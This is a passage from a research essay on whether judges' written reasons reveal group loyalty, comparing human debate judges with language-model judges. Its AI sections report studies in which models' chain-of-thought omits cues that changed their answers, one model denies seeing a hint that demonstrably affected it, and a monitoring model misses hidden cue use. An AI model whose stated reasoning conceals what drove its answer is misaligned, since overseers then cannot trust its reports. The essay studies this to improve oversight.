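Cohen chose students with strong party ties and told them that nearly all of a party's lawmakers agreed. Party endorsements often have less effect in other settings. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* cites research in which endorsements hardly changed attitudes to abortion, and a 2011 study by John Bullock in which policy information appeared to matter more than endorsements when people read extensive descriptions of an issue. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* surveyed the same people twice and found that endorsements were less likely to change their position on issues they considered important. Rasmus Skytte tested endorsements as they appear in real news coverage, and most people barely changed their views, according to Poliscidata's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*.

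Ferrari (2026) still found large effects in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, a survey of 798 American adults about eight policies, each described in a sentence or so. He estimates that support rose by about 30 percentage points among Republicans and fell by about 20 points among Democrats when respondents read that Republicans in Congress supported a policy and Democrats opposed it.

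A judge learns much more about a policy from a debate than from a single sentence, so a remark about her union would probably have a smaller effect than these endorsements.

### Race-neutral reasons for removing a juror

American lawyers can remove a limited number of prospective jurors without giving a reason, but since 1986 the Supreme Court has barred removals based on race. If the other side objects, the lawyer may have to give a race-neutral explanation. In *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, Sommers and Norton (2007) tested how much such explanations reveal. Participants chose which of two prospective jurors to remove. One was familiar with police misconduct and the other was skeptical about statistics, and the researchers varied which one was Black.

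The law article *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges* reports that participants were more likely to remove the same juror when he was described as Black. They rarely mentioned race when explaining their choice, and 96 percent said their most important reason was either the first juror's familiarity with police misconduct or the second juror's skepticism about statistics.

Both reasons are sensible for a prosecutor, and many participants who gave them were probably telling the truth. But as with the shoppers and the stockings, nobody could tell from the explanations whose choice had changed.

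Sommers and Norton concluded that people are reluctant to admit the influence of race even when they are unaware of the legal restriction, so fear of breaking the law does not fully explain their silence. Admitting to racial bias is more shameful than admitting to following a union, so debate judges might be more candid about a union than these participants were about race.

### Reasons that change to suit the candidate

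Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, report six studies of hiring and college admissions in which race or gender influenced people's choices. Participants justified those choices by giving more weight to whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. The researchers argue that this lets people appear unbiased to themselves and to others.

For example, a man and a woman may apply for the same job, one with the better degree and the other with more experience. An employer who wants to hire the man can say that education matters most if he has the better degree, or that experience does if he has more of it. Either reason would be convincing on its own. Researchers can see the bias only by swapping the qualifications and comparing the reasons.

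Debate researchers could use the same comparison. Suppose debater A has the better evidence about emissions and debater B has the better evidence about household costs. Half of the union members judging the debate read that their union supports A, and the other half read that it supports B. If 70 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second call emissions the decisive issue, the union's position has changed that share by 30 points, even if no judge mentions the union. Researchers would still not know whether it changed the judges' reasons or their verdicts first.

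Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found the same kind of shift in their 2005 paper *Constructed Criteria*. Participants assessed applicants for jobs such as police chief and redefined the job's requirements to match the credentials of an applicant of the favored gender. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. This suggests that the shifting criteria helped cause the biased choices and were not just an excuse for them.

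### A proposal for fixing a judge's criteria in advance

Researchers could adapt this remedy for AI debate, though nobody appears to have tested it there. Before the debate, Ruth would receive the question and a short neutral description of the tax, with no mention of who supports or opposes it. The form would read:

> List up to four things that should decide whether the country adopts this tax. Divide 100 points among them. For each one, write what debater A would have to show to win on it.

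Ruth might give 50 points to household costs, 30 to the effect on drought and 20 to how easily the government could run the scheme. Under household costs she might write, "A farm family with two trucks should not lose money." The researchers would save her answers, which she would keep beside her while reading the debate. Afterwards she would decide who had won on each criterion and give a verdict. She could add a criterion or change the points, but the researchers would keep the original version and ask her to explain the change on the form.

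If Ruth chose B because of the remark about the union, she would now have to say which criterion B had won on. She might find that A had met her test for farm families. She could still choose B, but the form would show that she had gone against her own criteria.

The remedy may work less well in a debate than it did in hiring. Participants could set the hiring criteria before learning an applicant's gender, but Ruth already knows that she is a farmer. If she also knows what her union thinks of the tax, she may choose criteria that favor its position. Researchers would do better to use questions on which the judge's group has no well-known position, or at least to ask the judge beforehand what she thinks her group's position is.

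Debate is also supposed to raise considerations that the judge could not have listed herself, such as the passport in the vacation example. She would have to ignore these if she could not add criteria, but being able to add them also means she may choose ones that suit her group. Researchers could check for this by comparing the criteria that judges add when they have read the remark with those they add when they have not.

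Bias could also shift from the choice of criteria to the scoring. Scoring whether an applicant has a degree takes little judgment, but Cohen's students disagreed about whether the same program offered good jobs or menial ones. Ruth could keep all her original criteria and still find A's evidence on farm costs unconvincing because her union opposed the tax. To test whether the form helps, researchers could use the same four-group design as in the test of thinking aloud.

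### Three explanations for silence

The three explanations for why a judge doesn't mention her group's influence suggest different experiments. The table shows roughly what each explanation would predict for judges in Ruth's union.

| What researchers do | She did not know | She did not want to say | She treated it as information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let her answer in secret | Few more admissions | More admissions | Few more admissions |
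| Ask what the union's position told her about the tax | Often nothing specific | Often an evasive answer | A specific belief, such as that farmers would lose money |
| Show that the union never studied the proposal | The influence may persist | The influence may persist | The influence shrinks |

The explanations can overlap. Ruth could infer something about costs from the union's position without realizing the source of her belief, or she could know the source and be embarrassed about it.

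#### Not wanting to say

Cohen's envelopes made it harder for the experimenter to match students to their answers, and the students still did not report significantly more influence. This is evidence against embarrassment as the main explanation, but it is not strong because there were only 29 students. The envelopes also wouldn't lead students to report influence they would rather not admit to themselves.

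Survey researchers have another way to protect people who would rather not admit something. They could give half the judges a list of four possible influences and ask only how many applied, not which ones. The other half would receive the same list plus "my union's position." If the averages were 1.8 for the shorter list and 2.1 for the longer one, about 30 percent of judges would have counted the union, without any individual revealing that she had. If only 12 percent said yes when asked directly whether the union had influenced them, the difference would suggest that many knew it had and did not want to say so. The direct question and the longer list both name the union, so the difference could not come just from reminding judges of it. The method needs large samples, and judges who count an influence privately may still be wrong about it.

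#### Not knowing

If secrecy made no difference to what judges reported, it would be more likely that they were unaware of the influence than that they were hiding it. Cohen's students thought that party lawmakers influenced other people more than themselves, which fits with their knowing how such influence works but not noticing it in their own case. But someone hiding the influence would give the same answers. Researchers could reward judges for accurate reports, as Morris and colleagues rewarded their observers, but they would need to know how much each factor actually counted in each judge's decision, which can't be worked out from a single debate.

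#### Treating the group's position as information

Under the third explanation, the judge gave her conclusion without its source, and was neither ignorant nor dishonest. Ruth has no time to work out what a carbon tax would cost farmers, but her union may employ people who have worked it out. If the union opposes the tax, that is some evidence that farmers would lose money. She may have written "Rural families would lose money" because she inferred it from the union's position.

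Some experiments support the defense. They show that people rely less on their party once they know more about a policy, as we would expect if they use endorsements in place of missing facts. In research described by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019), Democrats choosing between sales and income taxes supported whichever their party backed, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, taking a larger share of income from poorer people. In two large experiments, Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that policy information weakened the influence of party endorsements, but thinking harder alone did not.

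Ferrari's experiment tested the defense another way, by telling some participants that lawmakers in their own party sometimes support policies that many of its voters would reject after careful thought. The warning made participants less confident that they could infer a policy's content from its supporters. Ferrari estimates that it reduced the effect of the endorsement by about 14 points among Republicans who read that their party supported a policy. Among Democrats who read that Republicans supported it, the reduction was 6 points and could have been chance. The warning had no detectable effect when Democrats supported the policy and Republicans opposed it. If partisans used endorsements only as information, the warning should have had more consistent effects. Ferrari cautions that the experiment was not designed to separate the use of information from loyalty.

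A group's position can also be informative because it is unexpected. Cohen's students rated a program more favorably when its supporters seemed to go against their usual views, as when Republicans supported generous welfare. *Consensus is a Cue for Quality* (2024) likewise found that people treated support from the other party as a sign that a policy was good, which someone who only wanted to follow her own party would have no reason to do.

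But the defense does not explain all of Cohen's results. His reports stated the welfare payments in dollars, so students could judge whether $250 a month was generous without knowing a party's position. In the job-training experiment, some students read a version with clear scientific evidence that the program worked. Knowing that Democrats opposed the program lowered these students' support for it without changing how strong they rated the arguments. They may have inferred some other drawback from the opposition, but they had less reason to substitute the party's position for evidence they already found strong.

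Even when party influence is weaker, people may be thinking about their group rather than the substance of a policy. *Policy over party* (2026), the NOMIS Foundation's summary of research by Tappin and McKay, notes that some people may use policy details to work out which position suits their group. A union member who learns that a tax raises fuel prices could conclude that people like her are supposed to oppose it, without considering whether the household payments would cover the cost.

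The defense justifies relying on a group better than it justifies omitting the group from one's stated reasons. A student who had deliberately used her party as a source of information had little reason to give it a low rating in an anonymous questionnaire. She might have remembered only the conclusion and not its source, but then her low rating would partly reflect not knowing that the party had influenced her.

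Researchers could test the defense with union members who judge the carbon tax debate. Some would read that their union opposes the tax, and others would read the same about a farming institute that has equal expertise but no members. If judges wanted information about farming, the union and the institute should influence them about equally. In another version, an independent audit would show that farm families break even. The union's opposition should then matter less to judges who had used it to estimate costs, unless they distrusted the audit. Judges moved by loyalty to the union would be more likely to stay with B and give a new reason.

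Even if Ruth was relying on the union for information, leaving it out of her explanation makes her reason harder to check. If she had written during the debate, "The union says rural families would lose money," debater A could have asked whether the union had counted the equal payments.

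## Can the written reasoning of AI judges be coded in the same way?

Many debate experiments use a language model as the judge, and the model usually writes reasons with its verdict. Coders can apply a codebook to those reasons much as they would to a person's. Unlike with Ruth, researchers can also give an AI judge the same debate again without the remark about the union and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers have run many such tests on language models, mostly outside debate, and found that the written reasoning often leaves out what changed the answer.

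### Reasoning before and after the verdict

A language model writes its text in order, and what it has already written affects what it writes next. Reasoning written before the verdict, known as a chain of thought, can therefore help produce the verdict. If researchers request an explanation afterwards, the model writes it after the verdict is already given, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict and is more like a justification than thinking aloud.

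Many recent models also produce separate reasoning before the answer that users see, so one verdict can come with two sets of reasons. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the two and found that the separate reasoning showed awareness of hints that the visible answer left out. A coder who had only the visible answer would undercount how often the model noticed a hint.

Asking an AI judge for its reasoning before its verdict can also change the verdict, as it can with people. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved models' performance on complex tasks. Researchers can at least measure this reactivity in an AI judge by running the same debates with and without the request.

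### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

Here, reasoning counts as faithful if it reports the factors that changed the answer. Ruth's form was unfaithful by this definition, even if she was sincere. Some researchers instead ask whether the written steps produce the answer, and test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake.

The standard test of the first kind comes from Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a cue unrelated to the question, such as arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)", and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the cue when its answer shifted towards the one the cue favoured. The explanations systematically left the cue out. In a test with demographic cues, they also found explanations that justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the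 stereotype.

To apply the test to debates, suppose an AI judge reads 400 debates twice, once without a remark that a union opposes the proposal and once with it. The researchers select the debates in which the verdict changes from A to B, say 60 of them, and then count the verdicts whose reasoning cites the union. If 15 do, the mention rate is 25 percent.

Some of the 60 verdicts might have changed anyway, because an AI judge's answers can vary between runs. If the researchers repeated the debates without the remark and 20 verdicts went from A to B, the remark would account for only about 40 of the 60 changes. If all 15 mentions were among those 40, the mention rate would be 38 percent. A study that skips the repeat run will count some judges as concealing the remark's influence when the remark didn't change their verdicts.

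*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* reports that the reasoning of one of these models, DeepSeek R1, was faithful 39 percent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, although a hint had demonstrably affected its answer.

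### Political cues and where they appear

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with cues about a user's views. Some suggested that the user was liberal or conservative, and others concerned ethics, equality, trust in authorities or the user's expertise. One scenario was a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. It either summarized the user's views or was raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

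The researchers counted reasoning only if it stated an intention to adapt the answer to the user's views, a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. All 15 models met this standard more often when the cue was in the user's message than when a tool returned it, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also met it more often when the cue was a summary. The table shows the rates for one model, Qwen 3.5-9B, when its answer followed a cue that a tool returned.

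| Source of the cue | Summary of the user's views | Raw material |
|---|---|---|
| Short profile | 87% | 68% |
| Browser history | 52% | 37% |
| Personal notes | 45% | 42% |
| Emails | 26% | 10% |
| Slack messages | 11% | 15% |

When the same cues appeared in the user's message, this model's rate was 83 to 97 percent. So how often a model's reasoning mentions an influence can vary widely, even for one model and one kind of cue.

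Ruth's union came up in half a sentence, which may make its influence particularly hard to detect. Gema and colleagues describe an experiment by Agatha Duzan and Asa Cooper Stickland (2026), who used a second model to look for signs of influence in the first model's reasoning. When the prompt told the first model to act on a cue and hide it, the second model detected 60 to 94 percent of the changes in behavior. When the cue was only a casual aside, detection fell by more than 40 percentage points in two of the four settings.

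Debate researchers can't get a rate for group identity from these results, because Gema and colleagues' main results pool the political cues with the other four kinds. The cues also described the user, so a model that followed them was deferring to someone else's views, whereas Ruth was loyal to her own group. Some answers may also have matched the cue by coincidence. Gema and colleagues included an answer only if the model had taken no firm position on the same question without the cue, but they did not require the cue to have reversed the model's answer.

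A low mention rate also need not mean a lot of silent influence. Gema and colleagues multiply the share of answers that follow the cue by the share of those whose reasoning does not state the decision:

$$\text{silent adoption} = \text{cue-following rate} \times (1 - \text{mention rate}).$$

A model that follows cues 20 percent of the time and says so in 10 percent of those cases has a silent adoption rate of 18 percent. A model that follows cues 60 percent of the time and says so in half of those cases looks much more candid, but its silent adoption rate is 30 percent. Anyone choosing an AI judge should look at both the disclosure rate and the silent adoption rate.

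Telling the model to disclose more did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues added an instruction to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in silent adoption between cues in the user's message and cues from the tool for seven models, and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption of cues in the user's message rose.

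### What counts as a mention

An AI judge's reasoning is harder to code than a short reason like "Rural families would lose money" because it tends to cover everything. In both studies by Carro and colleagues, the judge is prompted to go through the strengths and weaknesses of each side. A judge that does this may well write "B notes that the farmers' union opposes the tax" as part of its summary, whether or not the union affects its verdict. If coders counted every such sentence, they would find identity in almost all of the reasoning.

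The proposed codebook can handle this, since it already separates relying on a group from mentioning one. But coding the whole answer as one unit no longer works well. Coders should first mark the passages where the judge weighs the arguments or explains its choice, then apply the identity codes only to those passages.

The choice of coder also affects the results. *Lie to Me* scored the same reasoning in two ways and got overall faithfulness rates of 69.7 and 82.6 percent. The two methods differed by 43 points on sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with someone else's opinion. These hints are probably the closest to a group's endorsement. Gema and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as their coder and GPT-5.6-Luna as a check. Their chance-adjusted agreement was 0.75, but GPT-5.6-Luna found more admissions for every model. Neither coder saw the final answer while reading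 the reasoning, which is good practice, but both could see which view the cue favored and how the model had received it. Their expectations could therefore have affected the comparison between conditions.

Longer reasoning gives a coder more chances to find a relevant phrase. Gema and colleagues found that, for two of the models, a setting for more reasoning led the models to mention the cue more often, while the share of answers following the cue hardly changed. They could not tell whether the extra text explained the decision better or was just more text.

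### Is silence always unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A cue might lead a model to take the argument about driving costs more seriously, and that argument might then decide the verdict. The reasoning would correctly describe the argument's effect on the verdict but omit the cue's effect on the argument. Nora's explanation similarly omitted the remark about her union, which had made the cost argument convincing. A coder asking whether the union influenced the verdict would still be misled, but calling the rest of the reasoning invented would be unfair.

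More mentions of a cue are not always an improvement either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) altered models' internal activity to make their reasoning acknowledge cues more often. The paper warns that this might only make a model dwell on the cue, which could increase its influence. With the alteration, the rate of hidden cue use ranged from about 19 to 77 percent, depending on the model and the cue.

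Researchers can also look inside a model for traces of a cue's effect. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) used activation patching, copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the answer reverts. Across 30 pieces of reasoning with a cue from an authority, the size of the patching effect had almost no correlation (0.006) with whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue. The sample was small and selected for large patching effects, so the paper leaves open whether the two are related.

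A more practical test is whether the reasoning helps someone detect an influence they would otherwise miss. Gema and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Luna the prompts and final answers of eight models, with and without the reasoning, and asked how far each answer had been adapted to the user. With the reasoning, it ranked an answer that had followed a cue above one that hadn't about 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The reasoning added only one or two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when a tool had returned the cue. Coders might learn nearly as much from the transcript and verdict alone.

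### When models report their weights accurately

Models do better when researchers ask directly about specific factors. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher weighted total. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not guess his preferences from common sense. The training data included 50 choices for each character but not the weights.

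The researchers then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices. They asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute in separate sessions, so that it could not look back at its choices and infer the answer. The table shows the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

| Model's training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None on these choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
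| Trained on the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The training on accurate reports also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never learned, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best figures are not far below those for people choosing rental homes, but the comparison is loose because Plunkett and colleagues pooled weights from many kinds of choice, while the study of homes compared weights within each person.

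These results are compatible with the low mention rates. Plunkett and colleagues point out that they tested whether a model can report a factor when asked about it, whereas the cue tests measure whether the model mentions the factor in its reasoning. They also do not claim that the models examined their own workings. Training a model to choose in a certain way may also have taught it a matching description. A coder could use an accurate description either way, but five numbered attributes are much easier to report on than half a sentence in a debate.

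### Judges that are told who they are

An AI judge has no union or party, so researchers who want it to have a point of view usually assign one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using debates on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. They gave the judge a true or false general belief about the topic and told it to "respond authentically from this perspective". In a later prompt, they required the judge to take the belief into account but allowed it to revise the belief if the debate provided strong enough reasons. The judge then explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

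In some panels of several judges, the prompt also included a demographic profile with one attribute from each of five categories: disability, religion, race, gender and politics. A judge might be a lifelong Republican or Democrat, for example. Rahman and colleagues also used personas for the AI judges in their COVID-19 study.

Such a judge might write, "As a lifelong Democrat, I find B more credible." The persona may well have changed its verdict, which would make the admission accurate. But the prompt supplied the identity and asked the judge to speak from it, so the sentence shows that the judge followed instructions. The mention rate would depend largely on the prompt's wording and would be weak evidence of how often a judge admits to a loyalty that nobody told it to express. Carro and colleagues also suspect that judges may have found the instructions contradictory, and that some of the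 verdict results reflect a compromise between them rather than a change of belief.

Instructions can also keep a judge from mentioning a factor. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, the debaters received a description of the judge's outlook, but the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, received no persona and was prompted to use an "analytical and objective tone". If its reasoning never mentioned a group, the prompt might be the reason.

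That study found that when the debaters took turns, the judge favored whichever spoke second in nearly every pairing of models, even though each model had opened some of the debates. The researchers inferred this from win counts. Because the judge explained itself before each verdict, it would be worth having coders check how often it cited having the last word.

### Giving a judge a loyalty without telling it to use one

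To learn whether an AI judge's reasoning reveals group influence, researchers need a judge that responds to a group without being told to. The simplest design mentions identity only in the background material, not in the instructions. The judge could receive a file saying that the person it is assisting belongs to either a farmers' union or a teachers' union, and the debate could include or omit the remark that the farmers' union opposes the tax. If the remark raised the share of verdicts for B by 12 points with the farmer's file and by 3 with the teacher's, the 9-point difference would be due to the match between the person and the union. Every version would use the same neutral request for reasons. This design would still measure deference to a user, as in the experiment by Gema and colleagues.

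A second design would adapt the method of Plunkett and colleagues. Researchers would train a model on verdicts in which a union's endorsement always counted for a fixed amount, without stating the rule. They would confirm from new verdicts that the model had learned the rule, then ask the model for its reasoning and code it. They would know the size of the influence, and no prompt would have suggested mentioning it. However, training on verdicts alone could change how the model writes its reasoning.

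Carro and colleagues tried a third way of inducing a belief in three small models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it answered questions as a particular character, such as an astronomer or someone afraid of flying, and worked out how it differed from the model's usual activity. While the model judged a debate, they kept its activity from falling below a set level in the direction of that difference. This can work with no persona in the prompt, so a judge that mentioned its identity could not be repeating its instructions. However, the method instilled the intended belief less well alone than combined with written instructions.

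### What rerunning a debate makes possible

Researchers can estimate how much a remark affects an AI judge's verdict in a single debate, whereas with human judges they can estimate only an average effect across many people. If the AI judge chooses B in 18 of 20 runs with the remark about the union and in 9 of 20 without it, the remark has raised the chance of a verdict for B by about 45 percentage points. Coders can then compare this known influence with the reasoning from the 20 runs that included the remark.

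Carro and colleagues already have data of roughly this form. They showed each debate to two panels of AI judges that differed only in the belief assigned to one member. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. Coders could count how many of the judges whose final answers differed between the two panels cited the other judges' opinions. They would have to read carefully, because the member with the different belief also made different arguments.

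Experiments on people can test only the features that researchers thought to plant. With AI judges, the search for features that affect decisions can be automated. Gema and colleagues cite a method by Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) that finds factors which change a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning.

### What does not carry over to people

An AI judge assigned a belief behaves differently from a person who holds one. Carro and colleagues ran the same kind of debate with both kinds of judge and measured how often they chose the correct statement.

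| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People with a true general belief (47) | 62% | 70% |
| People with a false general belief (45) | 20% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, assigned a true belief | 91% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, assigned a false belief | 13% | 8% |

People with false beliefs often changed their minds, while the model moved slightly further towards the belief it had been given. The human groups are small, and only the improvement across all 92 people was statistically significant. Models also differ. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 percent, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17 to 6 percent.

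If assigned beliefs affect verdicts so differently from real ones, there is little reason to expect the stated reasons to match. Ruth may leave out her union because she has forgotten the remark or would be embarrassed to cite it. A model's omission is more likely to depend on its training and prompt. Moving a cue from a message to an email can change the mention rate by 70 percentage points or more. A mention rate of 25 percent for an AI judge therefore can't be used to estimate the rate for members of Ruth's union, which would require a separate experiment.

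## How much influence can be inferred from coded reasons?

A mention rate misses judges like Ruth, who was influenced by her union but didn't mention it, and includes judges like Tom, who mentioned it without being influenced. Researchers who know how common both errors are can correct the rate. Otherwise, they can still use an experiment to put an upper bound on how many of the influenced judges mentioned the influence.

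### Correcting the mention rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem with medical tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and explained how to adjust it. For judges, let $\pi$ be the share whom the factor influenced and $m$ the mention rate. Let $s$ be the share of influenced judges who mention the factor, and $f$ the share of uninfluenced judges who do. The mentions come from both groups, so

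$$m = s\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.20 and $f$ is 0.10. If $s$ is 0.40, the influenced share is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33. If $s$ is 0.25, it is 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67. With 300 judges, the first case would mean that the union influenced 100, of whom 40 mention it, and that 20 of the other 200 mention it too. The second would mean that it influenced 200, of whom 50 mention it, and that 10 of the other 100 mention it too. In both cases, 60 of the 300 judges mention the union, so $m$ is 0.20.

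Some values of $s$ are impossible. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong pair of error rates can produce a share below 0 or above 1. In this example, $s$ can't be 0.15, because then at most 15 percent of judges would mention the union even if it had influenced everyone. Instead, $s$ must be at least 0.20, so the influenced share could be anything from 11 to 100 percent. If influenced and uninfluenced judges mention the union equally often, the mention rate doesn't depend on how many judges the union influenced, and the formula divides by zero.

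A very low mention rate is also uninformative when few influenced judges mention the influence. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about an AI judge that checked other AI agents' work. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault, so when it flagged nothing in one batch, the paper concluded that this was almost no evidence of how many faults there were. Similarly, if a union influenced 40 percent of 200 judges and each influenced judge had a 2 percent chance of mentioning it, there would be a one in five chance that nobody mentioned it.

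*Catching One in Five* also warns against combining rates that measure different things, such as the share of fault types caught and the share of conversation turns flagged. For debate verdicts, $s$, $f$ and $m$ must come from the same question and the same code. Researchers can't use the rate at which influenced judges mention the union anywhere in an answer to correct a count of judges who gave it as their main reason. If they use the same codebook and equally accurate coders throughout, $s$ and $f$ already include the coders' mistakes.

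#### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Dividing by $s-f$ magnifies any error in the mention rate. Suppose researchers have explanations from $n$ judges, and have estimated $s$ from $n_s$ influenced judges and $f$ from $n_f$ uninfluenced ones. In this notation, the variance that Edwards and colleagues give is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \frac{\hat\pi^2 s(1-s)}{n_s} + \frac{(1-\hat\pi)^2 f(1-f)}{n_f}\right].$$

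With 400 judges, a mention rate of 20 percent has a margin of error of 4 points. If $s$ is known to be 0.40 and $f$ to be 0.10, the influenced share is 33 percent with a margin of 13 points. If the researchers estimated $s$ and $f$ from 50 judges each, the margin is 27 points, so the share could be anywhere from about 6 to 61 percent.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with a similar result. Of 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive. The correction reduces this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. Researchers who study a rare influence on verdicts would likewise need a good estimate of how often uninfluenced judges mention it.

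The confidence interval Rogan and Gladen proposed for the formula is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Researchers can instead simulate the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of items from scientific reviews as similar or not, then corrected the share it called similar. To get an interval, the researchers redrew the data and both accuracy rates 10,000 times and repeated the correction each time.

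### Why the two rates are hard to learn

Researchers cannot measure $s$ because they have no group of judges known to have been influenced by a remark. With a rapid HIV test, a laboratory can first establish who has HIV and then see how many of those people the test detects, but no laboratory method can establish which judges a remark influenced.

The rate of false mentions is somewhat easier to estimate. If researchers leave the remark about the union out of some debates, it can't have influenced the judges who read them, and any who mention the union must have thought of it themselves. But their rate of mentions probably underestimates $f$ among judges who did read the remark, because the remark can remind judges of the union, which is partly why Tom mentioned his.

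#### When partisans report an effect that did not happen

The rate of false mentions also depends on how researchers ask. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, told people that a colleague had accused Tony Cornish, a Republican former state legislator in Minnesota, of making inappropriate sexual comments. When asked whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him against a moderate Democrat, 87 percent of Democrats said less likely, and 57 percent of Republicans said it made no difference.

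Graham and Coppock also ran an experiment in which only some people read about the accusation. Reading about it had almost no average effect on Democrats' support (0.02 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.32), but lowered Republicans' support by 2 points. If the accusation influenced no Democrats, then $f$ was 87 percent for them on this question. That is an extreme reading, because most Democrats would not have supported Cornish anyway, so their ratings had little room to fall, and some may have moved up while others moved down. But anyone who relied on the answers to this question would have concluded that the accusation hurt Cornish mainly among Democrats.

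Graham and Coppock suspected that many people had used the question to say what they thought of Cornish rather than whether their opinion had changed. To test this, they let some people state their level of support first. Across nine topics, this lowered the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. A debate judge gives her verdict before she explains it, which should have a similar benefit. But she might still answer yes to "Did your union's opposition make you more likely to choose B?" simply because she chose B and agrees with the union.

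#### Why a rate from one influence may not fit another

Even if researchers learned that 30 percent of judges swayed by a debater's jargon mention it, they couldn't assume the same rate for judges swayed by their party, whose influence may be easier to recognize or harder to admit. A planted endorsement is also a single sentence, whereas someone who has belonged to a party for thirty years may apply its view without any reminder. For AI judges, moving the same kind of cue from a user's message to an email drastically changed the mention rate.

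The correction for the reviews of scientific papers depended on the same assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured GPT-5.4's accuracy on 164 pairs, applied it to 65,704, and lists as a limitation that the accuracy might not be constant. The two sets of pairs involved the same task, but a researcher who uses $s$ from a study of jargon to correct a count of party mentions is changing both the influence and people's reasons for not mentioning it.

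The rates can also differ between groups of judges. Suppose a union endorsement influences a third of farmers and a third of teachers, and 10 percent of uninfluenced judges in both groups mention it. If 40 percent of influenced farmers mention it but only 25 percent of influenced teachers do, then 20 percent of all farmers and 15 percent of all teachers will mention it. A researcher who uses the farmers' rates for everyone will conclude that the endorsement influenced 33 percent of farmers and 17 percent of teachers. Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating the rates separately for each group unless there is good reason to think they are equal.

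### Limiting how many influenced judges spoke up

Researchers don't need to guess $s$ if they have planted an influence and measured its effect on verdicts. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, moving the rhetorical device from side B to side A raised the share of judges who chose A by 17.2 percentage points, from 49.7 to 66.9 percent.

If every judge could judge both versions afresh, some would choose whichever side used the device, some would choose whichever side didn't, and the rest would choose the same side both times. The difference of 17.2 points equals the share who follow the device minus the share who avoid it. At least 17.2 percent of judges must therefore follow it, and more if anyone avoids it. Both versions contain the device, on opposite sides, so the difference does not show how many verdicts would change if researchers removed the device.

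In the debates with a device, 13 of 194 coded explanations (6.7 percent) alluded directly to a bias. Even if the device moved all 13 of those judges, at most 39 percent (6.7/17.2) of the judges it moved could have alluded to it.

The verdicts lower the upper limit on the share of judges who followed a device and also alluded to a bias. A judge who followed the device must have chosen the side that used it, and only 8 of the 13 judges who alluded to a bias chose that side. Those 8 are 4.1 percent of the 194, so at most 4.1/17.2, or about 24 percent, of the judges who followed a device alluded to a bias. The true share could be zero, since all 8 might have chosen the same side in either version.

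#### How far to trust the limit

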